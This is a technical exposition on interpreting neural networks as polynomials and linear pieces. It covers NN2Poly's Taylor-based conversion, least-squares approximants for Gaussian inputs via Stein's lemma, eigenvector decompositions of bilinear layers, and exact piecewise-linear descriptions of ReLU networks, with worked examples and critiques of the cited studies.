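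The Taylor series around 0 for the sigmoid and for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU equal to ln(1 + e^u), converge for |u| < π, twice the range for tanh. In their 2021 paper, Morala and colleagues generated data from random quadratics in three inputs, trained networks with 4 or 10 hidden units, and ran 500 simulations for each combination of settings. Softplus networks always gave the smallest errors and tanh networks the largest, which agrees with the difference in range. Raising the Taylor order from 3 to 5 or 7 lowered the average error a little but made it much more variable, as one would expect if some networks have potentials outside the range where the series converges.

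ReLU has no Taylor series at zero, because its slope jumps there from 0 to 1 and the derivative does not exist. Expanding around another point is no solution. Around u = 1, for example, the series is simply u, which is wrong for every negative u. The method therefore cannot handle the example network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), as it stands. If we replace both ReLUs with softplus, whose expansion starts ln 2 + u/2 + u²/8, we get

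½·((x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)) + ⅛·((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²) = x2 + ½·x1·x2

This polynomial has a main effect of x2 and an interaction, like the original, but it approximates a different network. At (1, 1), the softplus version outputs 1.43 and the ReLU version outputs 2. The function ln(1 + e^(ku))/k gets closer to ReLU as k grows, but the coefficient of x1·x2 also grows, as k/2, and the series converges only for potentials with absolute value below π/k. With k = 10, the coefficient is 5 and the series does not converge for a potential of 0.32.

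### From one layer to many

NN2Poly, the method that Morala and colleagues developed for networks of any depth, carries polynomials forward through the network:

1. Write the potential of each unit in the first hidden layer as a polynomial of degree 1 in the inputs.
2. Substitute this polynomial into the Taylor expansion of the activation function, multiply out and collect the terms.
3. Form the potentials of the next layer by taking weighted sums of the resulting polynomials, coefficient by coefficient.
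4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output. For a classifier, stop before softmax, which leaves one polynomial per class.

From the second hidden layer on, step 2 has to raise a whole polynomial to a power, and the same monomial can arise in several ways. Suppose a unit in the second layer computes tanh(0.8·h), where h is the first unit worked out above, without the bias. Its potential is approximately

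P = 0.8·(0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.0417x1³ − 0.125x1²·x2 − …)

and tanh(P) ≈ P − P³/3. P itself contains x1²·x2 with a coefficient of 0.8·(−0.125) = −0.1. The cube of P contains it too, as a product of three first-degree terms, and contributes −(1/3)·3·0.4³ = −0.064. The coefficient in the new polynomial is the sum, −0.164.

In general, the algorithm must account for every way of splitting a monomial into factors. For x1²·x2·x3 there are 11, ranging from the whole monomial as a single factor to the four separate factors x1·x1·x2·x3. NN2Poly lists them with an algorithm from Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*. It can reuse the list for x1²·x2·x3 for x3²·x2·x5 by relabelling the variables, which saves a lot of time and memory.

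### Capping the degree and constraining the weights

Third-order expansions in four hidden layers would produce a polynomial of degree 81, so Morala and colleagues discard every term above a chosen total degree, usually 3, at each layer. They justify this by observing that the higher coefficients tend to be close to zero in practice. In the two-layer example, the cap removes terms of degree 5, 7 and 9, which were already unreliable because the third-order expansions omit some contributions to them. A cap of 3 does more harm if the output depends on a product of four inputs, because that product has degree 4.

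The second repair keeps the potentials small. Morala and colleagues scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1, and during training they force the weights into each hidden unit, including the bias, to have an L1 norm of 1. This means that their absolute values add up to 1. It follows that

|u| ≤ |w0| + |w1|·|x1| + … + |wp|·|xp| ≤ |w0| + |w1| + … + |wp| = 1

On this range the cubic is never more than 0.095 away from tanh. Since tanh returns values between −1 and 1, the same argument applies to each later layer. The output layer needs no constraint if it is linear. In the R package, the norm only has to stay at or below 1, and after each batch of training data the software scales down any weights whose norm exceeds 1. Users can choose the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) instead, but this doesn't guarantee that the potential stays between −1 and 1. For example, a unit with 100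 weights of 0.1 has an L2 norm of 1 and a potential of 10 when all its inputs are 1.

The constraint slows learning. Morala and colleagues show a training run of 900 passes through the data in which the error hardly changed for the first 200. More seriously, the constraint has to be in place during training, so a hospital would have to train a new network, and the polynomial would not describe the one it already uses. Rescaling the inputs doesn't solve this, because the first-layer weights would have to grow by the same factor to keep the function unchanged. The hospital could, however, run its network on real patients' data and record the potentials. If they stay well inside the range of convergence, the expansion may work without the constraint, as it did for some networks in the 2021 simulations.

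Constrained networks also tend to be almost linear. Consider a unit with 100 independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1, and a weight of 0.01 on each. Its potential u has a standard deviation of 0.058, and at u = 0.058, tanh(u) differs from u by about 0.1%. Training can make a unit less linear by concentrating its weight on a few inputs, but random initialisation is unlikely to do so. Morala and colleagues report that NN2Poly matches randomly initialised networks perfectly under the constraint, which is unsurprising given this near-linearity. They accept that the real test is whether a constrained network can learn anything useful.

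### Recovering known polynomials

In their first demonstration, Morala and colleagues generated 500 samples from 4x1 − 3x2·x3 with a little noise and normally distributed inputs. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units, with and without the constraint, and capped the polynomials at degree 3. The polynomial closely matched the constrained network but not the unconstrained one, because the potentials narrowed from layer to layer in the constrained network and spread out in the other. Averaged over ten constrained networks, the two largest coefficients belonged to x2·x3 and x1, and the rest were small.

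This is a good result for a method meant to find interactions, because the polynomial revealed a product of two inputs that the constrained network had learned. A tanh network can represent such a product near zero only with the help of its biases. The averaging over ten networks matters, though. In the 2021 paper, Morala and colleagues trained four softplus networks on the same data from a quadratic in two inputs, changing only the random initialization. All four polynomials were acceptably accurate, but their coefficients differed widely from each other and from those of the original quadratic. The polynomials behaved similarly where there were data and differed elsewhere. Ordinary polynomial regression on the same data came much closer to the original coefficients, so it is the better choice for learning about the data.

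In a larger simulation, Morala and colleagues varied the number of hidden layers. They generated data from random polynomials of degree 2 in five inputs and used networks with 1, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers of 50 or 100 units, all with constrained weights. They expanded each activation function to order 8, capped the approximating polynomials at degree 3 and repeated each configuration 20 times. The error between polynomial and network was low for tanh networks but grew with the number of layers. It was even lower for softplus and sigmoid networks, where it fell with depth.

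Only the tanh networks predicted satisfactorily. The softplus and sigmoid networks had trouble learning the data, so their lower errors don't necessarily make them the better choices. The errors are plain mean squared errors, which are very low for any network that has learned to return nearly the same number everywhere. Reporting the fraction of variance unexplained would have shown whether the low errors for softplus and sigmoid reflect a good approximation.

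Morala and colleagues compared their R package with others using another known polynomial, 2 − 2x1 + 5x2·x3 + 3x4, and a fifth input that has no effect. NN2Poly gave the largest coefficient to x2·x3 and the correct signs to x1 and x4. It also gave some weight to third-degree terms such as x2·x3·x4, which are not in the original polynomial. Morala and colleagues attribute these terms to spurious relationships that the network had learned. If the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, these terms affect the output less than single-input terms with the same coefficients, because a product of three inputs has a ninth of the variance of a single input.

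The other packages did not show the interaction clearly. NeuralSens measures how fast the output changes with each input. For the term 5x2·x3, the rate of change with x2 is 5x3, which is positive about as often as it is negative, so NeuralSens showed a large effect of x2 but no clear direction. LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, assigned very little importance to either x2 or x3.

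### House prices and forest types

The Boston Housing data describe 506 areas of Boston in the 1970s using 13 inputs, and the task is to predict the median home value in each area. Morala and colleagues trained ten constrained networks, each with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units, on 404 of the areas. The polynomials, capped at degree 3, closely matched the networks. Each polynomial has 560 coefficients, more than the number of training areas, which illustrates the advantage of computing the coefficients from the weights.

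On average, the four largest effects came from single inputs. Three of these inputs lowered the predicted value as they increased: the share of residents whom the data set classes as lower status, the crime rate and the distance to centres of employment. The fourth, the number of rooms, raised it. The share of homes built before 1940 did not appear among the 20 largest coefficients. Morala and colleagues find these results consistent with expectations. This is reassuring about the networks, but it is weak evidence that the polynomial approximates them accurately, since a regression on the house prices would probably produce similar coefficients.

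Covertype is a much larger data set, with 581,012 patches of forest in Colorado. The task is to use 54 inputs, such as elevation and soil type, to predict which of seven types of forest grows on each patch. The network again had three hidden layers of 100 tanh units and classified 71.7% of the test patches correctly. The table shows how often the polynomials chose the same class as the network, and the mean squared error of the class scores for three of the forest types.

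| Highest degree | Same class as the network | MSE, spruce/fir | MSE, lodgepole pine | MSE, cottonwood/willow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.342% | 0.0045 | 0.00004 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 99.339% | 0.0044 | 0.00004 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 95.311% | 0.0501 | 0.00014 | 0.419 |

The paper's sentence reporting these agreements labels both of the first two as degree 2. The 99.342% figure is for degree 1, since the confusion matrix for that degree shows agreement on 115,438 of 116,202 patches.

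Morala and colleagues attribute the drop at degree 3 to the rapid growth of higher-order terms outside the range where the expansion is accurate. For a single tanh, the cubic is closer than the straight line up to u = 1.59, so the problem arises only at fairly large potentials. With several layers, it starts at smaller potentials. The third-degree Taylor polynomial of tanh(tanh(tanh(u))) is u − u³, which gives 0 at u = 1, while the true value is 0.566 and the straight line gives 1. The line is the better approximation from about u = 0.87, so adding cubic terms can make the approximation worse even if every potential stays within the limit of 1.

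Even so, the chain's squared error at u = 1 is only 1.7 times as large for the cubic as for the line. On Covertype, going from degree 2 to degree 3 multiplied the error by about ten for six of the seven forest types. Potentials well above 1 could explain this, and Morala and colleagues do not state whether they constrained this network's weights. A programming error could also explain it. Version 1.0.0 of their software fixed a long-standing bug that had produced wrong results for some high-order monomials, according to the changelog on R-universe (2026), a site that hosts R packages. It is unclear whether the bug affected the published figures.

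At degree 1, a weighted sum of the inputs for each class, with 385 coefficients in total, gives the same prediction as a network with 26,407 weights and biases on nearly every patch. Always predicting lodgepole pine, the network's most common prediction, would match it on only 51% of patches. So the conversion worked, but the network was almost linear, and many simpler methods would have done as well, including a linear regression on the network's scores. This result is little evidence of how well NN2Poly handles interactions, since a polynomial of degree 1 has none. The 1,485 additional coefficients per class at degree 2 reduced the squared errors by only 3 to 13%.

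The network may have been so simple because of the constraint, if there was one, or because the inputs affect the forest type almost linearly. To decide between these explanations, it would help to know the accuracy of the same network trained without a constraint and of a linear classifier trained directly on the data, but the paper reports neither. The 70.6% accuracy it cites for an older, simpler network doesn't settle the question. If an unconstrained network were far more accurate than 71.7%, the constraint would have prevented the network from learning the interactions that NN2Poly is supposed to find.

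Morala and colleagues also use the polynomials to diagnose an error. The network never predicted aspen, and it classified 1,872 of the 1,960 aspen test patches as lodgepole pine. Elevation has a negative coefficient in the polynomial for aspen, which Morala and colleagues consider incorrect because aspen is typical of high plains and mountains. They conclude that the polynomial shows what the network failed to learn. However, the confusion matrix had already shown this failure, and the coefficient is not obviously wrong. All the patches are in the mountains, so a negative coefficient would be right if aspen grows at lower elevations than most of the other forest there. The polynomial for the difference between the aspen and lodgepole pine scores would better explain the misclassification.

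### The software and its limits

The R package, nn2poly, accepts networks from Keras and Torch, or a list of weight matrices with the name of each activation function. It supports tanh, the sigmoid and softplus, and could support other differentiable functions, but not ReLU. Morala and colleagues also demonstrate it on a classifier of three penguin species with four body measurements as inputs. The polynomials matched the network's classification of all 83 test penguins. Versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 both came out on 17 July 2026. Besides the bug fix, R-universe lists a faster algorithm for splitting monomials into factors. Third-degree terms computed with an earlier version are probably worth recomputing.

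The development version lets users expand the activation functions around a point other than zero. This helps if a unit's potentials cluster around 2, for example, because the series for tanh around 2 converges up to a distance of 2.5. It does not help much if the potentials range widely on both sides of the centre, since a Taylor polynomial matches the function best at one point and does not depend on where the potentials fall. The failure at u = 2 comes from the Taylor expansion, not from using a cubic. The cubic that fits tanh best by least squares between −2 and 2 gives 0.76 at u = 1 and 0.89 at u = 2.

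## Least-squares polynomials for Gaussian inputs

A least-squares polynomial minimizes the mean squared error over the whole input distribution, so it is a better choice than a Taylor polynomial when the potentials (the weighted sums entering the activation functions) range widely. To find its coefficients, we need averages such as E[f·x1] and E[f·x1·x2]. We can estimate these by sampling, but Belrose and Rigg showed how to compute them from the weights of a network with one hidden layer if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians.

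### From many dimensions to one

An average over 784 inputs is normally a 784-dimensional integral. With normal inputs we can avoid it, because any weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself normal. In the notation of the previous section, the potential uj of hidden unit j has mean mj = w0j + Σi wij·E[xi]. Its variance sj² follows from the weights and the covariances of the inputs, and is just the sum of the squared weights if the inputs are independent with variance 1. The average output is then

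E[f] = v0 + Σj vj·E[σ(uj)]

and each average on the right is over a single number. For ReLU it has a closed form:

E[ReLU(u)] = m·Φ(m/s) + s·ψ(m/s)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and ψ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) is its density. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in language models, has a similar formula. For tanh and other activation functions without a formula, numerical integration in one dimension is quick and very precise.

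The linear coefficients also depend on how the output varies with each input, and this is where Stein's lemma comes in. If X and Y are jointly normal, then

Cov(σ(X), Y) = Cov(X, Y)·E[σ′(X)]

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The lemma rests on the fact that the normal density satisfies ψ′(z) = −z·ψ(z), so for a standard normal z, integration by parts turns the average of z·σ(z) into the average of σ′(z). The general case follows because Y equals a multiple of X plus a constant and a remainder independent of X.

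For independent inputs with variance 1, the least-squares coefficient of xi is its covariance with the output. Applying the lemma to every hidden unit gives

Cov(f, xi) = Σj vj·wij·E[σ′(uj)] = E[∂f/∂xi]

So each linear coefficient is the network's average slope in that input. This also holds for correlated normal inputs, because least squares multiplies the input-output covariances by the inverse of the input covariance matrix, which cancels the effect of the correlations.

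The middle expression resembles Olden's importance formula, which sums vj·wij over the hidden units, but it multiplies each term by the unit's average slope. For a ReLU unit, this slope is Φ(m/s), the share of inputs on which the unit is active. For example, ReLU(x1 − 1) is active on 16% of standard normal inputs, so its term is 0.16 times what it would be in Olden's formula.

### The linear approximant of the example network

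In the example network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), each unit is active half the time, so the coefficient of x1 is ½ − ½ = 0 and that of x2 is ½ + ½ = 1. The average output is zero, so the best linear approximation is x2, with the R² of 0.733 calculated earlier.

We can check this by listing what the network computes in each of four regions, all equally likely:

| Active units | Output | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 |
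|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2·x2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the x1 + x2 unit | x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the x1 − x2 unit | x2 − x1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Taylor expansion around a point inside one of these regions gives that region's formula, and higher-order terms change nothing. Each formula is exact in its own region, but over the whole normal distribution each has an FVU of exactly 1, which is no better than always predicting the average output. The slopes average to 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, so the average of the formulas is x2, which explains 73% of the variance.

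ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, but this doesn't affect the average slope because a normally distributed potential is exactly zero with probability zero. The method also remains usable for tanh where the Taylor series diverges. For a potential with mean zero and standard deviation 2, the average slope of tanh is about 0.36, compared with a slope of 1 at zero. At u = 2, tanh is 0.964, the least-squares line gives 0.73, and the third-order Taylor polynomial gives −0.667.

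### Adding products of inputs

The coefficients of second-degree terms require averages of the form E[σ(X)·Y1·Y2], where X is a unit's potential and Y1 and Y2 are inputs. Belrose and Rigg write each input as its regression on the potential, Yi = αi + βi·X + εi, with slope βi = Cov(X, Yi)/Var(X). The remainder εi has mean zero and is independent of X. Multiplying out the product and averaging gives

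E[σ(X)·Y1·Y2] = β1β2·E[σ(X)·X²] + (α1β2 + α2β1)·E[σ(X)·X] + (α1α2 + Cov(ε1, ε2))·E[σ(X)]

with

Cov(ε1, ε2) = Cov(Y1, Y2) − Cov(X, Y1)·Cov(X, Y2)/Var(X)

All three averages on the right of the first equation are again one-dimensional.

For the first unit of the example, X = x1 + x2 has variance 2. Both αs are zero, both βs are ½, and the covariance of the remainders is 0 − 1·1/2 = −½. The one-dimensional averages are E[ReLU(X)·X²] = 4/√π and E[ReLU(X)] = 1/√π, so

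E[ReLU(x1 + x2)·x1·x2] = ¼·4/√π − ½·1/√π = 1/(2√π)

For the second unit, β2 is −½ and the covariance of the remainders is ½, which gives −1/(2√π). The network subtracts this unit, so E[f·x1·x2] = 1/√π ≈ 0.564. Since x1·x2 has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other terms of the quadratic, this is also its coefficient. The two units' contributions to x1² and x2² cancel, and the best quadratic is

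g(x) = x2 + 0.564·x1·x2

As calculated earlier, x2 leaves a variance of 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363 unexplained. The product term explains (1/√π)² = 1/π ≈ 0.318, which leaves 0.045. Dividing 0.045 by the total variance of 1.363 gives an FVU of 0.033, so R² is 0.967.

The least-squares polynomial has a quadratic term even though the network is piecewise linear. Applying Stein's lemma twice shows that the coefficient of x1·x2 is the average of the second derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, which is zero except at the creases between linear regions. Each crease contributes in proportion to the density of its unit's potential at zero, which here is 1/(2√π) for every unit. The quadratic term therefore reflects how much the slopes change from region to region, which an expansion inside a single region cannot show.

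The printed formula for E[σ(X)·Y1·Y2] contains a misprint. Its last term has the product α1α2·Cov(ε1, ε2), but the derivation gives the sum α1α2 + Cov(ε1, ε2). In the example, the printed formula would give a coefficient of 1.128, twice the correct value, and x2 + 1.128·x1·x2 is no more accurate than x2 alone. The sum in the paper's general theorem also stops one term too early, and the paper's statement of Stein's lemma holds only for inputs with mean zero. As of December 2025, Belrose and Rigg had not posted a revision of their first version, dated 3 February 2025, so implementing the method from the proof is safer than relying on the displayed formulas.

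The same approach extends to higher degrees and to gated linear units, which multiply an activation function's output by a second weighted sum. But a degree-n polynomial in k inputs needs on the order of k^n coefficients per output. Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the practical limit for layers with tens of thousands of inputs.

### Mixtures and the cost of an exact quadratic

For digit images, Belrose and Rigg use a mixture with one normal component per digit. They compute the covariances within each component, average them, and add the covariance due to differences between the component means.

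When the inputs come from a mixture, a linear coefficient is no longer just the average slope. Suppose a single input forms two narrow clusters around −1 and 1, and the network's output is a steep S-curve, flat at −1 on the left and at 1 on the right. The average slope is close to 0 because the output is flat within each cluster, but the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1. This is useful for a classifier, where the coefficients should also reflect how the scores differ between classes.

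The linear approximant is still easy to compute for a mixture, but the quadratic is not. With 784 pixels, the covariance matrix of the terms has 95 billion entries, more than an H100 graphics card can hold at ordinary precision. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the matrix is diagonal, with entries of 2 for squared terms and 1 for all others, so each coefficient has its own formula. Belrose and Rigg computed the quadratic under this assumption, then adjusted its coefficients by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

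Belrose and Rigg expect the result to be very close to the true optimum because the squared error is a convex function of the coefficients, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum, though it can still be slow. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted linear approximants to the fully connected part of an early layer of the language model GPT-2. After 3,000 steps of gradient descent the R² was about 0.25, while the exact solution reached 0.95. Descent is slow there because the inputs to that layer vary far more in some directions than in others, as digit images do. If Belrose and Rigg stopped too early, the best quadratic would fit better than they report.

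### Turning coefficients into pictures

No one can read 300,000 coefficients per class one by one. Belrose and Rigg arrange the second-degree coefficients for each class in a symmetric matrix Q and compute its eigenvectors, the directions that Q stretches or flips without turning. With eigenvectors vi of length 1 and eigenvalues λi,

xᵀQx = Σi λi·(vi·x)²

where vi·x is the weighted sum of the inputs with the entries of vi as weights. A sum over all pairs of pixels becomes a sum of at most 784 squares, and those with small eigenvalues often contribute little. Each eigenvector has one entry per pixel, so we can display it as an image.

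For the example network, Q has zeros on the diagonal and 0.282 in the other two places. The eigenvectors point along x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the decomposition is

0.564·x1·x2 = 0.141·(x1 + x2)² − 0.141·(x1 − x2)²

These are exactly the sums that the hidden units compute. We can't expect this match in general, because eigenvectors are always perpendicular and the weight vectors of different hidden units rarely are.

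The idea comes from *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024). Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and has no activation function, so the layer is exactly quadratic and its eigenvectors describe it without approximation error. Pearce and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, and on a similar collection of clothing images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors responded to features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

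Because of the square, an image that matches the pattern in one of these pictures contributes as much as an image that matches its negative. An image that overlaps with both the positive and the negative regions contributes little. Bright pixels in a bright area of the picture can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the rest of the image and on the linear terms.

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer. The network had to output "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or the photographic negative of that picture. They decomposed the difference between the scores for true and false and found one large positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvector measured similarity to the target picture and was enough alone to do the task. The task suits the method unusually well because the correct answer is the same for a picture and its negative, just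 as a number and its negative have the same square.

Training also affects how readable the eigenvectors are. In networks trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few outlying pixels. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits and left fewer large eigenvalues. The top eigenvectors were similar between training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means identical directions), so they are not just a product of the random initialisation.

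The main drawback is that few existing networks have bilinear layers. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), deployed language models still mostly use gated layers with an activation function, so a bilinear one has to be trained from scratch. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a precursor to the work by Pearce and colleagues, instead fine-tunes a language model to replace its activation function with a bilinear layer, which takes less compute. In both cases the eigenvectors describe a different network from the one already in use. Belrose and Rigg's approximants allow the same analysis of an existing ReLU network, but introduce an approximation error.

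### A digit classifier during training

Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST and saved copies of it during training. They computed linear and quadratic approximants of each copy and measured the approximants' FVU on the mixture distribution.

The FVU of the linear approximant began to rise sharply between training steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic's FVU stayed nearly constant over the same period, and at the end of training the quadratic still explained over 95% of the variance. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network went through a quadratic phase, in which it learned to use products of pixels. The rising linear FVU means only that the network's linear part accounted for a shrinking share of the output's variance. The network did not necessarily forget that part.

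The linear approximant began to fail within the first pass through the 60,000 training images, which takes 938 steps at 64 images per step. The timing is less informative than the order, because the learning rate was increasing over the first 1,000 steps and a different schedule might have moved the transition.

The FVU of both approximants fell in the first few hundred training steps. Belrose and Rigg suggest that training initially removes noise from the random starting weights. But the fall disappeared when they instead compared class probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Another possible explanation is that the variance in the FVU's denominator usually grows as a network learns to separate the digits, so the FVU can fall even if the absolute error does not.

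In a longer training run, Belrose and Rigg tracked images of the linear coefficients and the top eigenvector for the digit 3. Both started as noise, and a pattern emerged later in the eigenvector than in the linear coefficients. Both looked most like a 3 between roughly 4,000 and 16,000 steps. After that, the network began to overfit and the images filled with artefacts.

### Why simple functions come first

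Earlier researchers had seen the same order with other measures of complexity. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compared an image classifier during training with networks of two, four and six convolutional layers. The classifier's behaviour was consistent with learning increasingly complex functions without forgetting the simpler ones. The paper acknowledges that the right measure of complexity is unclear. Polynomial degree has the advantage of an exact definition, although the least-squares fit makes this measure depend on the input distribution.

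The average of a linear function over a set of images depends only on the mean of each pixel, and the average of a quadratic depends only on the means and covariances. A nearly quadratic network should therefore give similar average scores to real images and to synthetic ones with the same means and covariances. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks classify such synthetic images correctly. Networks did so early in training and became worse at it later. When the researchers edited images of one class to have the means and covariances of another, networks early in training assigned them to the second class. An earlier paper, *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), trained networks on increasingly accurate imitations of the data and also found that they use simple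 statistics first.

There are theoretical reasons to expect this order. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) points out that a layer with m inputs has roughly m^k independent components of degree k. A random starting direction has a squared overlap of about m^(−k) with any one of them. For 784 pixels, that overlap is about 1 in 800 for a linear component and 1 in 600,000 for a quadratic one, so the early training signal for products of pixels is very weak.

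Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, argue that the difficulty of learning a function depends less on its degree than on its leap, the number of new inputs the network must discover at once. The function x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 has a leap of 1 because each term adds one input to those already found, while x1·x2·x3 alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d² for the first function and d³ for the second. Their proof covers only a certain class of functions, normally distributed inputs, and networks with one hidden layer trained by a modified procedure.

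The order might also come from the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. Experiments on natural images can't easily distinguish this from a preference for simple functions. In either case, a good quadratic fit early in training doesn't guarantee a good fit later. A network can also end up with little low-degree structure, as the networks trained on modular addition did.

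### Removing the directions the approximant uses

A high R² shows that two functions agree on average, but not that the network depends on the inputs the approximant relies on. The linear approximant turns 784 pixels into ten class scores, so it can respond to at most ten directions in the space of images. A singular value decomposition of its coefficients finds these directions and ranks them by strength. To test whether the network also depends on them, Belrose and Rigg removed the strongest ones from every test image and ran the original network on what was left.

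Removing four directions brought the network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. With all ten removed, the linear approximant had to fail, because it gives every image the same scores. The network could still have used the other 774 directions, but its accuracy fell along with that of the approximants, which is strong evidence that it relied on the ten that Belrose and Rigg removed.

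Directions that the linear approximant leaves out can still affect the output. The linear approximant of the example network uses only x2, but x1 also affects the output whenever x2 is not zero. Setting x2 to zero hides this effect, because the network then computes ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1) = 0 for every x1. Removing a direction also removes every product that involves it, so this test cannot separate main effects from interactions.

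Belrose and Rigg also report no comparison with other sets of ten directions. The most informative comparison would be with the directions used by a linear classifier trained directly on the labels, because they might do nearly as much damage. If they did, we would learn more from the experiment about which features separate the digits than about this particular network.

### How far the method reaches

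MNIST is a favourable case because people find it hard to tell real digits from samples of a mixture of normal distributions fitted to them. Belrose and colleagues generated synthetic images from means and covariances alone. The digits were clearly recognisable, but the images generated for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, looked nothing like their classes. An approximant that is optimal for such synthetic images may be a poor guide to how a network treats real photographs. If assuming normal inputs is too restrictive, Belrose and Rigg recommend starting with the coefficients from their formula and refining them by gradient descent on samples from the distribution of interest.

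The method is restricted to one hidden layer because it relies on the potentials being normally distributed. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they are not normally distributed, and the potentials of the next layer generally are not either. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) carries averages through many layers, but for networks with random weights.

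One can still study the fully connected parts of a large model one at a time. Whipp did this for all twelve layers of three small language models, using recorded inputs to each part rather than inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The linear approximations had R² values from 0.22 to above 0.99, with no consistent pattern from early to late layers. Two models with the same size and activation function had very different R² values across their layers, so linearity seems to depend more on training than on architecture.

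Adding products of inputs helped surprisingly little. The R² rose by less than 0.01 in half of the 36 cases, and the largest gain was 0.13. Whipp concludes that low-order multiplication doesn't account for most of what the linear approximants miss. But the added term had rank 16, so it combined only 16 products of weighted sums. A full quadratic like Belrose and Rigg's can contain far more products and might capture more of what was missed. Still, the result suggests that the quadratic phase on MNIST may not carry over to language models.

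Whipp also found that a high R² can be misleading when a few outputs vary much more than the rest. For one layer of GPT-2, the pooled R² was 0.996, but the median R² of the individual outputs was 0.16. In another model, replacing a layer with a linear approximant whose R² was 0.96 raised the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 76 points. The approximants also depend on the layers before them. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that the R² of the fits dropped from 0.94 to 0.60 after five successive layers of a larger model, Mistral 7B, were replaced with linear maps.

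## Describing the network as a set of linear pieces

A ReLU network of any depth divides the input space into regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Unlike a polynomial approximation, this description is exact.

### The linear formula at one input

A ReLU unit either passes on its potential unchanged or outputs 0. If we fix which units are on, nothing nonlinear is left. Let D1 and D2 be diagonal matrices for the two hidden layers, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The network is then

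f(x) = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

and multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = w·x + c, where

w = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1

c = W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for any number of layers. All inputs that turn on the same units share the same local slopes w and intercept c.

These inputs form a linear region. As long as the earlier units keep their states, each unit's potential is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so whether the unit is on or off depends on a linear inequality. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities, so it has flat sides and contains the straight line between any two of its points.

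To extract the formula at a given input:

1. Run the network and record which hidden units have positive potentials.
2. Set the weights and biases into all other hidden units to zero.
3. Multiply the matrices to obtain w and c.

Standard software can also compute w as the gradient of the output at x, and c is then f(x) − w·x. For the example network at (1, 2), the potentials are 3 and −1, so only the first unit is on. Removing the second unit leaves w = (1, 1) and c = 0, and the formula x1 + x2 gives the correct output of 3.

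*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) extends this to any activation function made of straight segments. The entries of D become the slopes of the segments in use, and the segments' intercepts contribute to c.

### The four regions of the example network

The four regions listed in the previous section are wedges separated by the lines x2 = x1 and x2 = −x1. The standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so each wedge has a probability of one quarter. The output is 2·x2 in the right wedge, x1 + x2 in the top one, x2 − x1 in the bottom one and 0 in the left one.

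The slopes in x1 are therefore 0, 1, −1 and 0. They average to zero, which is why x1 has a coefficient of zero in the least-squares line. But a small change in x1 alters the output in the top and bottom wedges, which contain half of all input points. Squaring the slopes before averaging stops them from cancelling. Sudjianto and colleagues do this in their measure of joint importance, which weights each region by its number of training cases and scales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the squared slopes average 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, so x1 gets a quarter of the importance. The measure doesn't distinguish between inputs that act alone and inputs that act jointly.

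Local slopes can also fail to show the effect of large changes. With x2 fixed at 1, the slope in x1 is zero at both x1 = −2 and x1 = 2, but the output is 0 at the first point and 2 at the second. The output rises only in the top wedge, between x1 = −1 and x1 = 1.

We can combine the four pieces into one formula that doesn't mention the wedges:

f = max(min(2·x2, x1 + x2), min(0, x2 − x1))

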